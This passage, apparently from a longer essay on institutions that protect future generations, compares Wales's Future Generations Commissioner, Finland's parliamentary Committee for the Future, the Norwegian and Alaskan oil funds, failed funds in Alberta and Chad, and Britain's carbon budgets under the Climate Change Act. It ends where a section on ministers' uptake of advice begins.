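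*Fit for the Future?* (2026), by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd (the Welsh parliament), is the most careful account of what the law has achieved. The committee spent much of 2025 gathering evidence from officials, academics, charities and nearly 350 citizens, and found that progress had been too slow and uneven. Some public bodies now plan further ahead, but others treat the law as a form to fill in. The auditor general thought the law was "changing conversations" but not driving the system-wide change it was intended to bring. Nobody has yet used the law successfully to challenge a public body's decision.

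Supporters of the law gave the committee reasons for patience. The pandemic, Brexit and rising living costs had drawn attention away from long-term goals, and ten years is a short time to change how a government works. It is also hard to show what caused any particular decision. But the current commissioner, Derek Walker, accepted that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals. His *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) is more positive, saying that the law "works and it can create meaningful change". The committee's mixed verdict is more reliable because the committee heard from people with no stake in the office's success.

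The committee discussed enforcement at length. Some witnesses complained that the law lacked enforcement powers, while others feared that public bodies would stop cooperating if the commissioner became a regulator. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop, warned that Israel had given its commissioner a great deal of power and then lost the post after one term. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible, described the lack of enforceable rights as an "intentional policy choice".

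Funding is a more immediate weakness. The office has about £1.6 million a year to influence a public sector that spends nearly £30 billion, and section 20 reviews are expensive. Commissioners used to save up for them, until new accounting rules stopped the office from keeping reserves. It now relies on the government for the extra money, even when it wants to investigate that government. The committee called this unacceptable and asked that the Senedd, instead of ministers, appoint and fund the commissioner from about 2029. It also asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring cases to court.

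These proposals show where the committee and Rose disagree. Rose thinks mutual dependence helps guardians survive, while the committee thinks dependence on ministers makes a commissioner less candid. Both could be right, since the same arrangement could have both effects. By Rose's method, a right to go to court would probably add one point for the instrument and another for access to judges, raising the Welsh score to 14, one below Israel's.

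Eight days after the Senedd published the committee's findings, Hutt (2026) wrote that the law "underpins everything we do in Welsh Government". Labour then lost power in the May 2026 election, the first change of governing party in the office's ten years. Rhun ap Iorwerth of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, became first minister.

Early signs for the Welsh office's survival are good. The new deputy first minister, Sioned Williams, had sat on the committee that wanted to strengthen the law. Groves reports in *Wales' new Deputy First Minister faces questions for the first time* that she also holds the social justice post, which covered the law under Labour. The committee's members came from four parties, so the office seems to have support beyond the party that founded it. The offices in Israel and Hungary also had broad support at the start, but continued support matters more, and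 in Wales it had lasted for a decade.

The commissioner has been willing to challenge the new government. In July, Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) reported that Walker was opening a section 20 review of energy policy, including decisions by the Welsh ministers. His predecessor, Sophie Howe, had used the power twice and told the committee that threatening to use it sometimes got results. The power evidently still has some use despite the funding problem. Walker has also called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales, which shows how a guardian with a broad mandate can take up many subjects and come into conflict with many ministers.

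A planned motorway is a better test of influence. In 2019 a Labour first minister rejected a relief road for the M4 around Newport. Howe had opposed the road, but its cost also counted against it. In October 2026 the new government was preparing an announcement on the motorway's future, and Walker urged it not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). Reviving the road would undo the office's best-known success, even though the office itself had survived the change of government. A decision not to revive it would not necessarily show the office's influence, because the reason might still be the cost.

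The law gives the new government two occasions to show what it intends. The commissioner's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) notes that ministers will set new well-being objectives and must publish a report on future trends within a year of the election. The committee wants draft proposals for changing the law by June 2027. Procedures like these can't force a government to share the goal, but they make it harder to drop it unnoticed, as the Knesset did.

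### Politicians and citizens as guardians

Finland gave the task to elected politicians. Parliament set up its Committee for the Future as a temporary body in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its members come from the parties roughly in proportion to their seats. Once each parliamentary term, the government presents a report on the long-term future and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee also studies new technologies, but it rarely examines bills.

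A new Finnish majority has little reason to abolish the Committee for the Future, because the majority gets its own share of the seats, the committee can't block anything, and its members are elected. This design may therefore be safer from abolition than an independent guardian. Across all 25 offices for future generations, Rose found that independent guardians were closed at a higher rate than bodies made up of politicians, officials or interest groups.

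Two Finnish political scientists, Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, have asked whether legislatures face a trade-off between safety and influence. The committee's members must win re-election, so they face the same short-term pressures that guardians are supposed to resist, but they also vote on laws. In the Japanese experiments, groups made more sustainable choices when one of their own members spoke for future people, which is closer to the Finnish arrangement than to an outside adviser. However, the committee rarely handles bills, so it makes only limited use of the advantage of being inside the legislature.

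The political scientist Graham Smith has proposed another answer to the complaint that guardians are illegitimate, which is to have them work with panels of randomly selected citizens. The panels would hear evidence, discuss it and help decide what the office recommends. Future people can't choose or dismiss their guardian, so a guardian's views can look like one appointee's opinions. If a panel had helped write the advice, a minister who rejected it would also be disagreeing with an informed cross-section of the public.

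Citizen panels could increase a guardian's influence even if they did nothing to help the office survive. They might also somewhat limit how freely a guardian can interpret a vague mandate, because citizens rather than the guardian would decide whether, say, a new road serves future generations. But panel members are alive today and have their own interests, so panels don't solve the problem of representing people who don't exist yet.

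There is little evidence that panels would keep an office open. Hungary's ombudsman grew out of a public campaign, and Israel's commissioner became more popular over time, but neither had enough support to stop a determined majority. Everyone else can also easily overlook a panel of a hundred people. In Wales, where lawmakers wrote public involvement into the law, most of the citizens who spoke to the Senedd committee knew little about the law until someone explained it. They then liked its aims, but they judged it mainly by whether public bodies listened to them, and most felt that those bodies did not.

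## The financial record of savings funds in Norway, Alaska and elsewhere

A savings fund's accounts show how closely governments have followed its rule, whereas the influence of an adviser such as the Welsh commissioner is hard to trace. But the accounts don't show the governments' motives, and a rising stock market can make a careless government look disciplined.

### Norway's chalk line

Norwegian governments spent oil money for about 25 years before they had a rule for it. Skjæveland (2026), in *Handlingsregelen 25 år*, recounts that until 1980 they spent the money before earning it, and for the next twenty years they spent it roughly as it came in. Skjæveland led the finance ministry group that drafted the rule, so the account is well informed but not neutral.

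Norway's parliament set up the fund in 1990, when hardly anyone expected it to hold money. An official committee had doubted in 1983 that politicians could leave such savings alone, and the ministry's officials agreed. They made sure that oil income would first cover the deficit in the rest of the budget, and their projections in the early 1990s showed nothing left over. Skjæveland suspects that this is why the law's drafters could work undisturbed. They decided that the fund would invest only abroad, that all spending from it would go through the ordinary budget, and that the state could not borrow while the fund held money. These principles still apply, and they would probably have been harder to agree on if billions of kroner had already been available.

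The money began to arrive in the late 1990s, and by 2000 politicians were under growing pressure to spend it. On 29 March 2001 the government presented the guideline that ties withdrawals to the fund's expected real return, which the ministry then put at 4 percent a year. Spending was already close to that level and the fund was growing, so under the guideline politicians could expect to spend a little more each year. Officials still had to persuade ministers that this was safe. The ministers remembered the crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s, when unemployment tripled and the country's three largest banks collapsed.

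Officials first called the rule a chalk line, then dropped the name because chalk is too easy to rub out. The rule still has little legal force. It rests on a white paper that parliament endorsed, and a majority can spend more than the rule allows in any budget without breaking a statute.

### Withdrawals since 2002

*Strukturelt oljekorrigert underskudd målt som andel av Statens pensjonsfond utland*, a table on the Norwegian government's website, Regjeringen.no, gives the withdrawal rate for each year from 2002 to 2018. Dividing the deficits by the fund values in Regjeringen.no's *Revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2026* (2026) gives the later rates.

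| Years | Expected real return | Withdrawals as a share of the fund | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | 4% | 4.6 to 6.6% | A small fund, and falling share prices at first |
| 2006–2008 | 4% | 2.5 to 3.1% | Fast growth in the fund |
| 2009–2010 | 4% | 4.2%, then 3.9% | Financial crisis |
| 2011–2017 | 4% | 2.7 to 3.4% | Fast growth in the fund |
| 2018–2019 | 3% | 2.9%, then 2.8% | A lower expected return |
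| 2020–2021 | 3% | 3.6%, then 3.1% | Pandemic |
| 2022–2026 | 3% | 2.6 to 2.9% | Fast growth in the fund |

Withdrawals exceeded the expected return in seven of these 25 years, so Norway would have broken a strict annual limit in those years. But the guideline applies over time and allows extra spending in a downturn, and governments kept to it on those terms. Withdrawals averaged 3.7 percent while the expected return was 4 percent, and they have averaged 2.9 percent since the expected return became 3 percent.

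The four worst years came at the start, when the rule was new and could easily have lost its authority. Governments kept it as their target, but much of the fall in the rate came from growth in the fund, from 387 billion kroner at the end of 2000 to 1,390 billion at the end of 2005.

The yearly rates also suggest that the cut from 4 to 3 percent was a smaller sacrifice than it first appears. Governments had withdrawn 3 percent or less every year since 2014, so the minister who proposed the lower rate did not have to close any programmes. Norway gave up the option of spending about 85 billion kroner more a year, at the fund's value at the time, which was a real concession but an easier one than cutting a budget.

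The Ministry of Finance's *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026* (May 2026) put 2026 spending from the fund at 579 billion kroner, or 2.7 percent of the fund. The ministry's original proposal, *Fiscal policy in 2026*, had put almost the same amount at 2.8 percent because the ministry expected a smaller fund. This money pays for about 27 percent of the central government budget, according to the ministry's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026).

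The 579 billion is an underlying figure, which leaves out temporary swings in taxes and some other income. The ministry expected the actual transfer from the fund to be only 466 billion, mainly because a change in tax collection brought two payments into January. Such adjustments make sense, because a boom could otherwise hide overspending. However, the ministry that has to follow the guideline also calculates whether it has done so, and its estimates change. The figure for 2025 fell by nearly 24 billion kroner between the budget that parliament adopted in December 2025 and the revision the following May.

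The parties bargain over much smaller sums. For 2027 the government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner, again 2.7 percent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A November deal in parliament then added 7.4 billion, which hardly changes the withdrawal rate. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) lists the agreed measures, including cheaper diesel, a nationwide cap on the price of monthly transport passes and better dental cover for people over 75.

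### A 30 percent fall

The fund was worth 21,258 billion kroner at the start of 2026. If it lost 30 percent, about 14,900 billion would be left, and the same 579 billion in spending would be 3.9 percent of the fund, well over the guideline.

To return to 3 percent, the government would have to cut withdrawals by 133 billion kroner, or about 6 percent of state spending, to about 446 billion. The guideline lets governments close such a gap gradually, but even over five years they would have to find another 27 billion each year through spending cuts or higher taxes. The ministry's long-term projections, which Skjæveland cites, show only about 3 billion kroner a year available for new purposes up to 2033, after spending on pensions, care for an ageing population and defence, compared with 15 billion in the 2010s.

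Even a much smaller fall, of about 9 percent, would raise the withdrawal rate to 3 percent at the 2026 level of spending. The fund lost roughly a tenth of its value between February and April 2025, although it recovered over the summer. The ministry therefore recommends withdrawing about 2.7 percent in normal times. It estimates that withdrawals would then average 3 percent, because governments would spend more in recessions and adjust slowly after market falls.

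This margin is fairly thin, and the budget depends on the fund much more than it used to. Withdrawals rose from about 7 percent of the mainland economy in 2019 to nearly 13 percent in 2026, while their share of the fund changed little. A guideline that links spending to the fund's value allows this while the fund is growing, but commits later governments to painful cuts if the fund shrinks.

### Why a weak rule held

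The guideline may have survived simply because the fund grew, which let Norwegian governments obey it and still spend more almost every year. New oil and gas income has also kept coming in, and in 2026 the ministry expected to deposit more than it withdrew. Even a government that spent too much would therefore not necessarily have shrunk the fund. This will change, since the fund is already worth about five times as much as the oil and gas left in the ground.

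Growth can't explain why governments left so much unspent, though. In 2016 the guideline allowed withdrawals of 4 percent and the government took 2.7 percent. A government interested only in the next election could have spent the difference, about 97 billion kroner, and still claimed to obey the rule. Restraint had some immediate benefits, because much higher spending might have pushed up wages and interest rates and hurt exporters. But Skjæveland also reports that finance ministers from five parties followed the rule conscientiously, whatever they thought of it. Kristin Halvorsen, from the Socialist Left, told the ministry's top official that she couldn't promise to love the guideline but would follow it.

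The rule's simplicity probably helped. Politicians could compare the fund to a forest and tell voters that the country should cut only the yearly growth, and each autumn journalists can compare one published percentage with another. In 2014 two former finance ministers from rival parties warned an expert committee against making the rule more complicated, because politicians had put so much into it.

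The rules around the guideline may matter as much as the guideline itself. Skjæveland describes many attempts to get round it. Some politicians wanted to exempt spending abroad, or investment. Others tried to record the cost of replacing a lost frigate as a loan, and oil companies have asked to use carbon tax revenue before it reaches the fund. Each proposal had a respectable purpose, but each would have created a second budget outside the limit. Because all spending from the fund passes through one budget, anyone who wants more of its money must compete openly with hospitals and schools. Parliament later strengthened the law by banning the state from borrowing for budget spending while the fund has money.

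So the most important number is easy to change, while some of the ways around it are harder to use. This is close to the design that seemed to work best in the history of constitutions, with adjustable figures and a better-protected purpose. The design may also depend on Norway's circumstances. The country had a competent civil service and strong courts before it found oil, and a recent crisis had frightened its politicians. Another country could easily copy the guideline without having any of these conditions.

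### Alaska's two accounts

Alaska went further and wrote its fund into the state constitution. The constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside for a particular purpose, so creating the Permanent Fund required an amendment, which voters approved in 1976. At least a quarter of the state's income from mineral leases and royalties must go into the fund, and the state may use the principal only for investments that earn income. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages the money, valued the fund at $89.3 billion in April 2026 (*The Fund*).

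The amendment does not protect the fund's income in the same way. Realised earnings, such as dividends, rents and profits from selling investments, go into a separate earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority. The managers invest both accounts together, so the separation is purely legal, but it has largely determined what the political fights are about.

For decades, Alaska used its fund's earnings mainly to pay a yearly dividend, which began in 1982 and went to nearly every resident. A formula in state law set the amount. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, the state had a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, which reduced each payment to $1,022.

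Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The constitution puts the fund's income in the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the money should have gone out automatically, without an appropriation for the governor to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2017. It held that the 1976 amendment exempted deposits into the fund from the ban on earmarked revenue, but not the spending of its income. Dividends therefore needed a new appropriation each year, which the governor could veto like any other.

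In 2018 the legislature limited withdrawals from the earnings reserve to 5.25 percent of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. The limit dropped to 5 percent after three years. For fiscal year 2027, the average is $79.9 billion and the withdrawal is $4.0 billion. Averaging smooths out market swings, and while the fund was growing it kept the withdrawal below 5 percent of the fund's current value.

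This changed what the fund was for. The state had paid out $24.4 billion in dividends by mid-2018. Over the next seven and a half years, it withdrew $26.4 billion for dividends and public services combined, and the yearly withdrawal now provides about two-thirds of its general revenue. The 5 percent limit is an ordinary statute, so the legislature could exceed it by a simple majority. It has generally resisted doing so, even when Governor Mike Dunleavy asked for more money to pay larger dividends.

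### What the lock left out

Alaska's constitution bars the legislature from spending the fund's principal, and no legislature has done so. But this protects only the principal's nominal value. The principal does not keep its own realised gains, so the legislature has to transfer money from the earnings reserve each year to make up for inflation. It skipped this transfer for several years after the oil price fell. With annual inflation of 2.5 percent and no transfers, the principal would lose about 39 percent of its purchasing power in twenty years without anyone violating the constitution.

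Legislators have also put money back into the principal, adding $27.6 billion through inflation transfers and $8.3 billion through special appropriations over the fund's lifetime. So they have sometimes used the unprotected part of the system to do more for future generations than the text requires.

The two accounts also create the opposite danger. The state can withdraw only what is in the earnings reserve, so if the reserve ran out, the state could be unable to pay for schools despite having a fund worth nearly $90 billion. At the end of 2025, the state had $10 billion in realised income that it had not yet distributed. That would cover about two and a half years of withdrawals at the 2027 rate if the fund earned nothing more and the legislature skipped the inflation transfers.

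APFC's trustees want to merge the accounts and write a limit on yearly withdrawals into the constitution. The fund would then keep pace with inflation as long as its returns covered both inflation and the withdrawals, and legislators could no longer empty the earnings reserve. But the state could also draw on principal it cannot touch now when returns were poor, and a fixed 5 percent limit may prove too high. Norway reduced its figure with a white paper. An Alaskan amendment needs two-thirds of both chambers and then a majority of voters, so the limit would be hard to adopt and, if mistaken, hard to correct.

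Legislators have struggled to agree, partly because some won't put the withdrawal limit in the constitution unless it also guarantees a dividend. Others fear that a guarantee would leave too little for public services.

### The dividend as a test of policy feedback

Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, hoped it would give every resident a reason to defend the fund against politicians. Few founders have tried so deliberately to create policy feedback, so Alaska is a good place to see whether it works.

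In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 percent of voters opposed using the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings to pay for government. Legislators then left most of that money alone for almost two decades. They could legally have spent it by a simple majority at any time, so public opinion must have restrained them more than the law did. Plentiful oil revenue also made restraint easier for part of that time.

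The 2016 veto is harder to reconcile with the theory. The dividend was 34 years old and nearly every household received it, so it should have been among the safest programmes in the state. Yet Governor Walker was able to halve it with a single veto. Voters punished the decision to some extent. Walker abandoned his 2018 re-election campaign, and Dunleavy won after promising to restore full dividends. But Dunleavy could not get the legislature to return permanently to the old formula, and the 2025 dividend was only $1,000.

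One reason is that a second group now defends the withdrawals. Schools, health programmes and state employees depend on the same money as the dividend, and without it the state would have to cut services or bring back the income tax it abolished in 1980. Policy feedback now supports both sides, and neither has much immediate reason to want a smaller withdrawal, so the dividend has helped protect the fund as an institution without reliably protecting saving.

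### Alberta and Chad

The Canadian province of Alberta started a similar fund, the Heritage Savings Trust Fund, in the same year as Alaska. It was to receive 30 percent of the government's oil and gas revenue, but only an ordinary provincial law required this. When money became tight in the early 1980s, the government halved the share and began using the fund's income for current spending. In 1987, after the oil price crash, it stopped the deposits. The fund was then worth about C$12 billion. Thirty years later it was worth less than C$20 billion, a decline after inflation.

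Alaska suffered the same price crash but kept making its required deposits, which suggests that the constitutional rule mattered. Alaska's dividend may also explain the difference, because Albertans received no regular payment that would have made them notice when saving stopped. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. Alberta also invested differently in its early years, putting much of its fund into local projects and loans to its own public companies. Norway prevented this by investing its fund abroad.

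The same party governed Alberta from 1971 to 2015, so the goal faded without a change of party. The organisation survived, however, so a later government did not have to start again. The province has reinvested the fund's income in recent years and now aims to build the fund up to C$250 billion by 2050.

Chad's fund ended much faster. In 1999 the country passed a law reserving 10 percent of its direct oil revenue for future generations, with most of the rest going to areas such as health and education. The World Bank wanted these rules in return for supporting a pipeline through Cameroon. Oil began to flow in 2003. At the end of 2005, Chad's parliament abolished the future generations fund, which had accumulated less than $40 million, and added security to the priority areas for spending. The Bank suspended its loans but soon had to compromise. In 2008 Chad repaid what it owed for the project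 and the Bank withdrew.

Idriss Déby was president both when Chad adopted the law and when his government broke it. This fits Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example better than it fits an explanation based on hostile successors. Before construction, Chad needed foreign partners, and a promise to save was one of the conditions for getting them. Once the companies had spent billions of dollars on a pipeline they couldn't move, Chad no longer needed the promise to attract them. Déby also faced an armed rebellion and wanted money for the army. A poor country at war has a stronger case for spending now than Norway does, although Chadians had little chance to judge whether this was the best use of the money.

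These failures are fairly common. A 2008 IMF study of oil-producing countries by Rolando Ossowski and colleagues found that governments often changed, bypassed or abolished the rules of their oil funds, especially when those rules were rigid. It also found no clear sign that having a fund or a special fiscal rule made governments spend less of their oil income. Some countries may have adopted rules because they already had trouble controlling spending, which would make the rules look less useful than they are. But careful governments are probably more willing to create a fund, which would bias the results the other way.

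### When a judge may change the purpose

A fund can also keep its purpose for too long. Beryl Buck, a widow from Marin County in California, died in 1975 and left oil shares worth around $10 million to help the county's needy residents and support other charitable purposes there. In 1979 Shell bought the oil company, and the bequest grew to about $260 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the United States, with much poorer places across the bay.

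The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court in 1984 for permission to spend some of it in neighbouring counties. It relied on the doctrine of cy pres, from the old French for "as near as possible". This doctrine lets a judge redirect a charitable gift if its original purpose has become impossible, illegal or impracticable, but the new purpose must stay close to what the donor wanted. The foundation argued that Buck could not have foreseen such a large fortune and would not have wanted to confine it to one wealthy county.

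The court refused in 1986. Marin still had needy people and useful charities, so the trustees could carry out the purpose, and the judge did not accept that a more effective use elsewhere justified departing from it. A different decision would have let trustees treat the terms of almost any gift as optional, since there is nearly always a better use for money somewhere. But this protection had a serious drawback, because the same millions could have helped far more people in Oakland.

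American law has since loosened a little. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000 that most states have adopted in some form, also allows a change when the old purpose has become wasteful. English law goes further and lets a charity change a purpose that no longer provides a suitable and effective use of the money, taking account of the spirit of the gift and current social and economic conditions.

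Cy pres differs from the methods used in Alberta and Chad because the people who want the change must convince a judge who gains nothing from the money, and the new use must resemble the old one. Legislatures don't have to meet either condition when they redirect public savings, and a court order blocking an elected government's budget would be much harder to justify than one restraining a private foundation.

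The San Francisco Foundation gave up the trust, and a new foundation in Marin took it over. Under the settlement, part of the income went to projects based in the county that could also benefit people elsewhere. One of them became the Buck Institute, which studies the biology of ageing.

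## The legislative record of climate budgets in Britain and New Zealand

Britain introduced carbon budgets in the Climate Change Act of 2008, and New Zealand passed its own version in 2019. A British carbon budget limits emissions more than a decade ahead, whereas Norway's guideline limits government spending in the current year. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) counts 69 countries with framework climate laws, up from four when the British Act passed.

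Britain has since tightened its targets under both main parties, although one of those parties now wants to repeal the Act. New Zealand's parliament weakened one of its main targets in 2025, six years after almost every party had voted for it.

### One British budget from advice to verdict

The Act originally required Britain to cut emissions to 80 percent below their 1990 level by 2050. Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target to 100 percent, or net zero, in 2019. Ministers must also set interim five-year carbon budgets, each 12 years before it starts.

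The process begins with advice from the Climate Change Committee, an independent panel of experts. In February 2025 it recommended that emissions in the seventh budget period, from 2038 to 2042, be 87 percent below 1990 levels. Ministers can choose a different level, but they then have a duty to explain, meaning that the law requires them to publish their reasons.

The energy secretary, Miliband (2026), accepted the Committee's level on 2 June 2026 and proposed a cap of 535 million tonnes. Because he followed the Committee's advice, he did not have to explain a departure from it, but he still gave reasons for his decision, including less exposure to fossil fuel prices, new jobs and consistency with the Paris climate agreement. He also published an assessment of several possible levels. The Environmental Audit Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that had been studying the question since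 September 2025, also agreed with the Committee.

Both houses of Parliament must then approve the budget, but they can't amend it. This stage used to attract little attention. In 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, complained that the House of Commons had debated the sixth budget for only 17 minutes, and VoteClimate's *Climate-Related Parliamentary Votes* lists no contested vote on it. *UK Government Grants MPs Greater Say Over Net Zero Carbon Budget* (Cooper, 2026) reports that ministers promised MPs half a day to debate the seventh.

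The government must then publish a delivery plan with policies that can meet the cap. The Act sets no deadline beyond "as soon as is reasonably practicable", and the government had not published a plan for the seventh budget when it updated its guidance page, *Carbon Budgets*, in July 2026. Miliband expected policies for the earlier budgets to deliver most of the savings.

The Committee also reports on progress every year, and the government has to reply but doesn't have to agree. In June 2026 the Committee judged that Britain was on track for its fourth and fifth budgets but would have to electrify faster to meet later ones, as Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026) reported.

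The final accounts for Britain's fourth carbon budget, which ends in 2027, are due by 31 May 2029. On the same timetable, and after at least three more general elections, Parliament will learn in May 2044 whether Britain met its seventh budget.

| Period | Set by | Cap, million tonnes | Cut from 1990 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | Labour, 2009 | 3,018 | 23% | 1% below the cap |
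| 2013–17 | Labour, 2009 | 2,782 | 30% | 14% below the cap |
| 2018–22 | Labour, 2009 | 2,544 | 38% | 15% below the cap |
| 2023–27 | Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, 2011 | 1,950 | 51% | On track |
| 2028–32 | Conservatives, 2016 | 1,725 | 57% | On track |
| 2033–37 | Conservatives, 2021 | 965 | 76% | Third version of the plan published in 2025 |
| 2038–42 | Labour, 2026 | 535 | 87% | No plan by July 2026 |

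Labour set the second and third budgets, and Conservative-led governments met them. The coalition that took office in 2010 also set a demanding fourth budget, although some senior ministers had opposed its level. They settled for a review, which left the budget unchanged in 2014.

The wide margins are weaker evidence of effort than they look. The Committee concluded in 2019 that Britain had beaten the second budget because of accounting changes and a slow economy rather than policy. The third budget period included the pandemic.

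Ministers can also relax the next cap by carrying a surplus forward, which the Act allows. Adding the third budget's unused 391 million tonnes to the fourth would have raised that cap by a fifth, to 2,341 million tonnes. The Committee has advised against using surpluses this way. Raising a budget's cap directly is harder, because ministers must first ask for the Committee's advice and must show that circumstances have changed significantly.

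### Two defeats in court

The Act sets no fine for missing a budget. Britain hasn't missed one, so no judge has had to decide what the consequence should be, but judges have ruled on the government's plans for meeting the budgets.

In October 2021 Boris Johnson's government published its strategy for the sixth budget, and Friends of the Earth and two other groups sued. Officials had calculated that the policies whose effects they could estimate would deliver about 95 percent of the necessary cuts. The strategy presented to Parliament omitted that figure and the contribution of each policy, and the High Court ruled the strategy unlawful in July 2022.

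The government published a second version in March 2023, which included the numbers missing from the first. The court ruled against this version too in May 2024, because the minister had assumed that every policy would deliver in full without knowing enough about the risk that some would fail. Labour published a third version in October 2025, four years after the first.

After these rulings, the government could no longer abandon the goal simply by adopting an impressive cap and publishing a vague plan to meet it. The right to sue is also a hard power, and campaigners can use it, so the Committee doesn't need to. But the judges required only a credible plan and did not order the government to insulate homes or build wind farms. The rulings also gave ministers who disliked the Act a new reason to want it repealed.

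### From five opponents to a party vote

Labour passed the Act under pressure. Two Friends of the Earth campaigners, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, drafted a bill in 2005, and backbenchers from the three largest parties introduced it in Parliament. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader that December and wanted to soften his party's image, supported the bill while the Labour government still thought a law unnecessary. According to a former aide, the environment secretary, David Miliband (Ed's brother), said that Labour couldn't be the only major party against it. The government gave in and announced a bill in November 2006.

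In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for the Act, including 131 Conservatives. Five Conservatives voted against.

The agreement lasted through several changes of prime minister and two changes of governing party, but had ended by 2026. On 24 June that year, MPs approved the seventh budget by 332 votes to 94, according to Argus Media and Ayes and Noes' *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?*. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) lists 329 names in favour and 93 against. No Conservative voted in favour. The 93 named opponents were 85 Conservatives, six members of the right-wing populist Reform UK, one Democratic Unionist and one independent. Labour MPs cast 264 of the votes in favour, and Liberal Democrats, Greens and Scottish and Welsh nationalists cast most of the rest.

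The evening before, the House of Lords had voted 61 to 60 for a motion regretting the budget's likely effect on energy prices and industry, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Such a motion doesn't block legislation. Lord Deben was the only Conservative to vote against it. As John Gummer, he had helped introduce the original bill in 2005, and he later chaired the Committee for more than a decade.

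Labour held 403 of the 650 seats in the Commons, so the budget was never at risk of defeat. The Act itself has little protection, because it is an ordinary statute that a government with a majority can repeal. As in Israel and Hungary, broad support at the founding did not guarantee lasting protection.

### The case for repeal

Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) blames the Act for high energy bills and factory closures, and argues that Britain is making itself poorer while global emissions keep rising. A Conservative government would abolish the Climate Change Committee and adopt an energy strategy that puts cheap energy first. It would stay in the Paris agreement and continue to cut emissions, mainly through nuclear power.

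British industrial electricity is very expensive, but it is uncertain how much the Act contributes to the price. Jim Watson, an energy policy professor at University College London, told Carbon Brief that climate policies have costs, but that gas prices were the main cause of high bills. The Committee puts the net cost of reaching net zero at about 0.2 percent of national income over 25 years. Such forecasts depend heavily on future fuel and technology prices, so they can't show what any one household will pay.

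The argument about industry has some force, since the budgets count only emissions produced in Britain. If a chemical works closes and its customers import the same product, Britain gets closer to its target while the world's emissions may not fall at all. But the Act can't have started the decline of British manufacturing. Smeeton points out in *Analysis* that employment in the production sector fell from 8.6 million in 1970 to 3.9 million in 2002.

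Conservatives also object that the Act leaves energy policy to an unelected committee. This is mostly wrong, because the Committee advises while ministers propose and Parliament votes. Cameron had wanted to give the independent body power over the targets, and Labour refused. But Carbon Brief's reply that the government decides how to meet its targets doesn't fully answer the complaint. A legal cap and a judge checking the plan still limit a minister's options, and a voter who wants higher emissions in return for lower taxes can reasonably object to that.

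The complaint about lawsuits is weaker. The party's briefing lists challenges to the HS2 railway, a third runway at Heathrow and a national roads programme, but the challengers eventually lost all three cases. Litigation can still delay a project and add to its cost. The challengers' two clear victories were over the government's climate plans.

The Committee has far less formal power than Hungary's ombudsman or Israel's commissioner had, yet its opponents criticize it in much the same way, as an unaccountable body that overrides elected politicians. An adviser with weak powers can evidently still face this criticism if the law around it is strong.

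The Act has defenders who have gained from it. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025) records Ed Miliband quoting Rain Newton-Smith, head of the business group CBI, who called the Act "the bedrock for investment flowing into the UK". Policy feedback theory predicts such support from companies that relied on the targets when they built wind farms or factories. The Conservatives made the pledge despite this support and despite opposition from May, the party's former leader, who called it a "retrograde step".

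Individual politicians changed their minds quickly. Claire Coutinho, who as energy secretary had declared an "unwavering commitment" to the carbon budgets, was attacking the Act as central planning 18 months later. Another Conservative, Andrew Bowie, had praised the Act on his website but, when asked about this in the Commons in November 2025, confirmed that he now wanted to be rid of it (Parallel Parliament, *Energy*, 2025). These reversals are hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians keep inherited goals out of a sense of obligation, at least once their party has released them from it. Competition between parties, which had helped to create the Act, was helping to undermine it 20 years later. Reform was leading the polls at the time with a promise to "ditch net-zero" and was taking voters from the Conservatives.

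### A target kept and programmes cut

UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists the motion for a repeal bill that Bowie put down on 2 September 2026. The *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026) also has a page on Parliament's website. Backbench bills rarely become law without the government's help, so this one is a statement of intent. The next general election, due by August 2029, is a more serious threat to the Act.

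Labour still supports the Act but has changed its priorities. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. In October, after war in the Middle East had pushed up the cost of oil and gas, his chancellor, John Healey, announced that energy policy would now put lower prices first. Healey said the government was still "unshakably committed" to net zero by 2050, and Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) found no climate target that he had explicitly weakened.

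The spending decisions are less reassuring. To pay for defence, Healey took £1 billion from a programme to insulate and upgrade homes, and £700 million from hydrogen and carbon capture projects. He appears to have cut up to £4.7 billion more from the homes programme. He also ended a tax break on solar panels and extended a cut in fuel duty.

None of this breaks the Act, and some of it may do little harm. Cheaper electricity would encourage people to buy electric cars and heat pumps, so putting prices first could reduce emissions. But heating is one of the areas where Britain needs faster progress, and a cap for 2038 doesn't prevent cuts to this year's insulation spending. If the cuts make the sixth carbon budget impossible to meet, the government will have to find other policies or expect another lawsuit. The Committee's next annual report, due in June 2027, should give a first indication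 of the cuts' effect.

### Whether ministers take the advice

Three academic studies have looked at the Act's influence on politicians, using quite different evidence.

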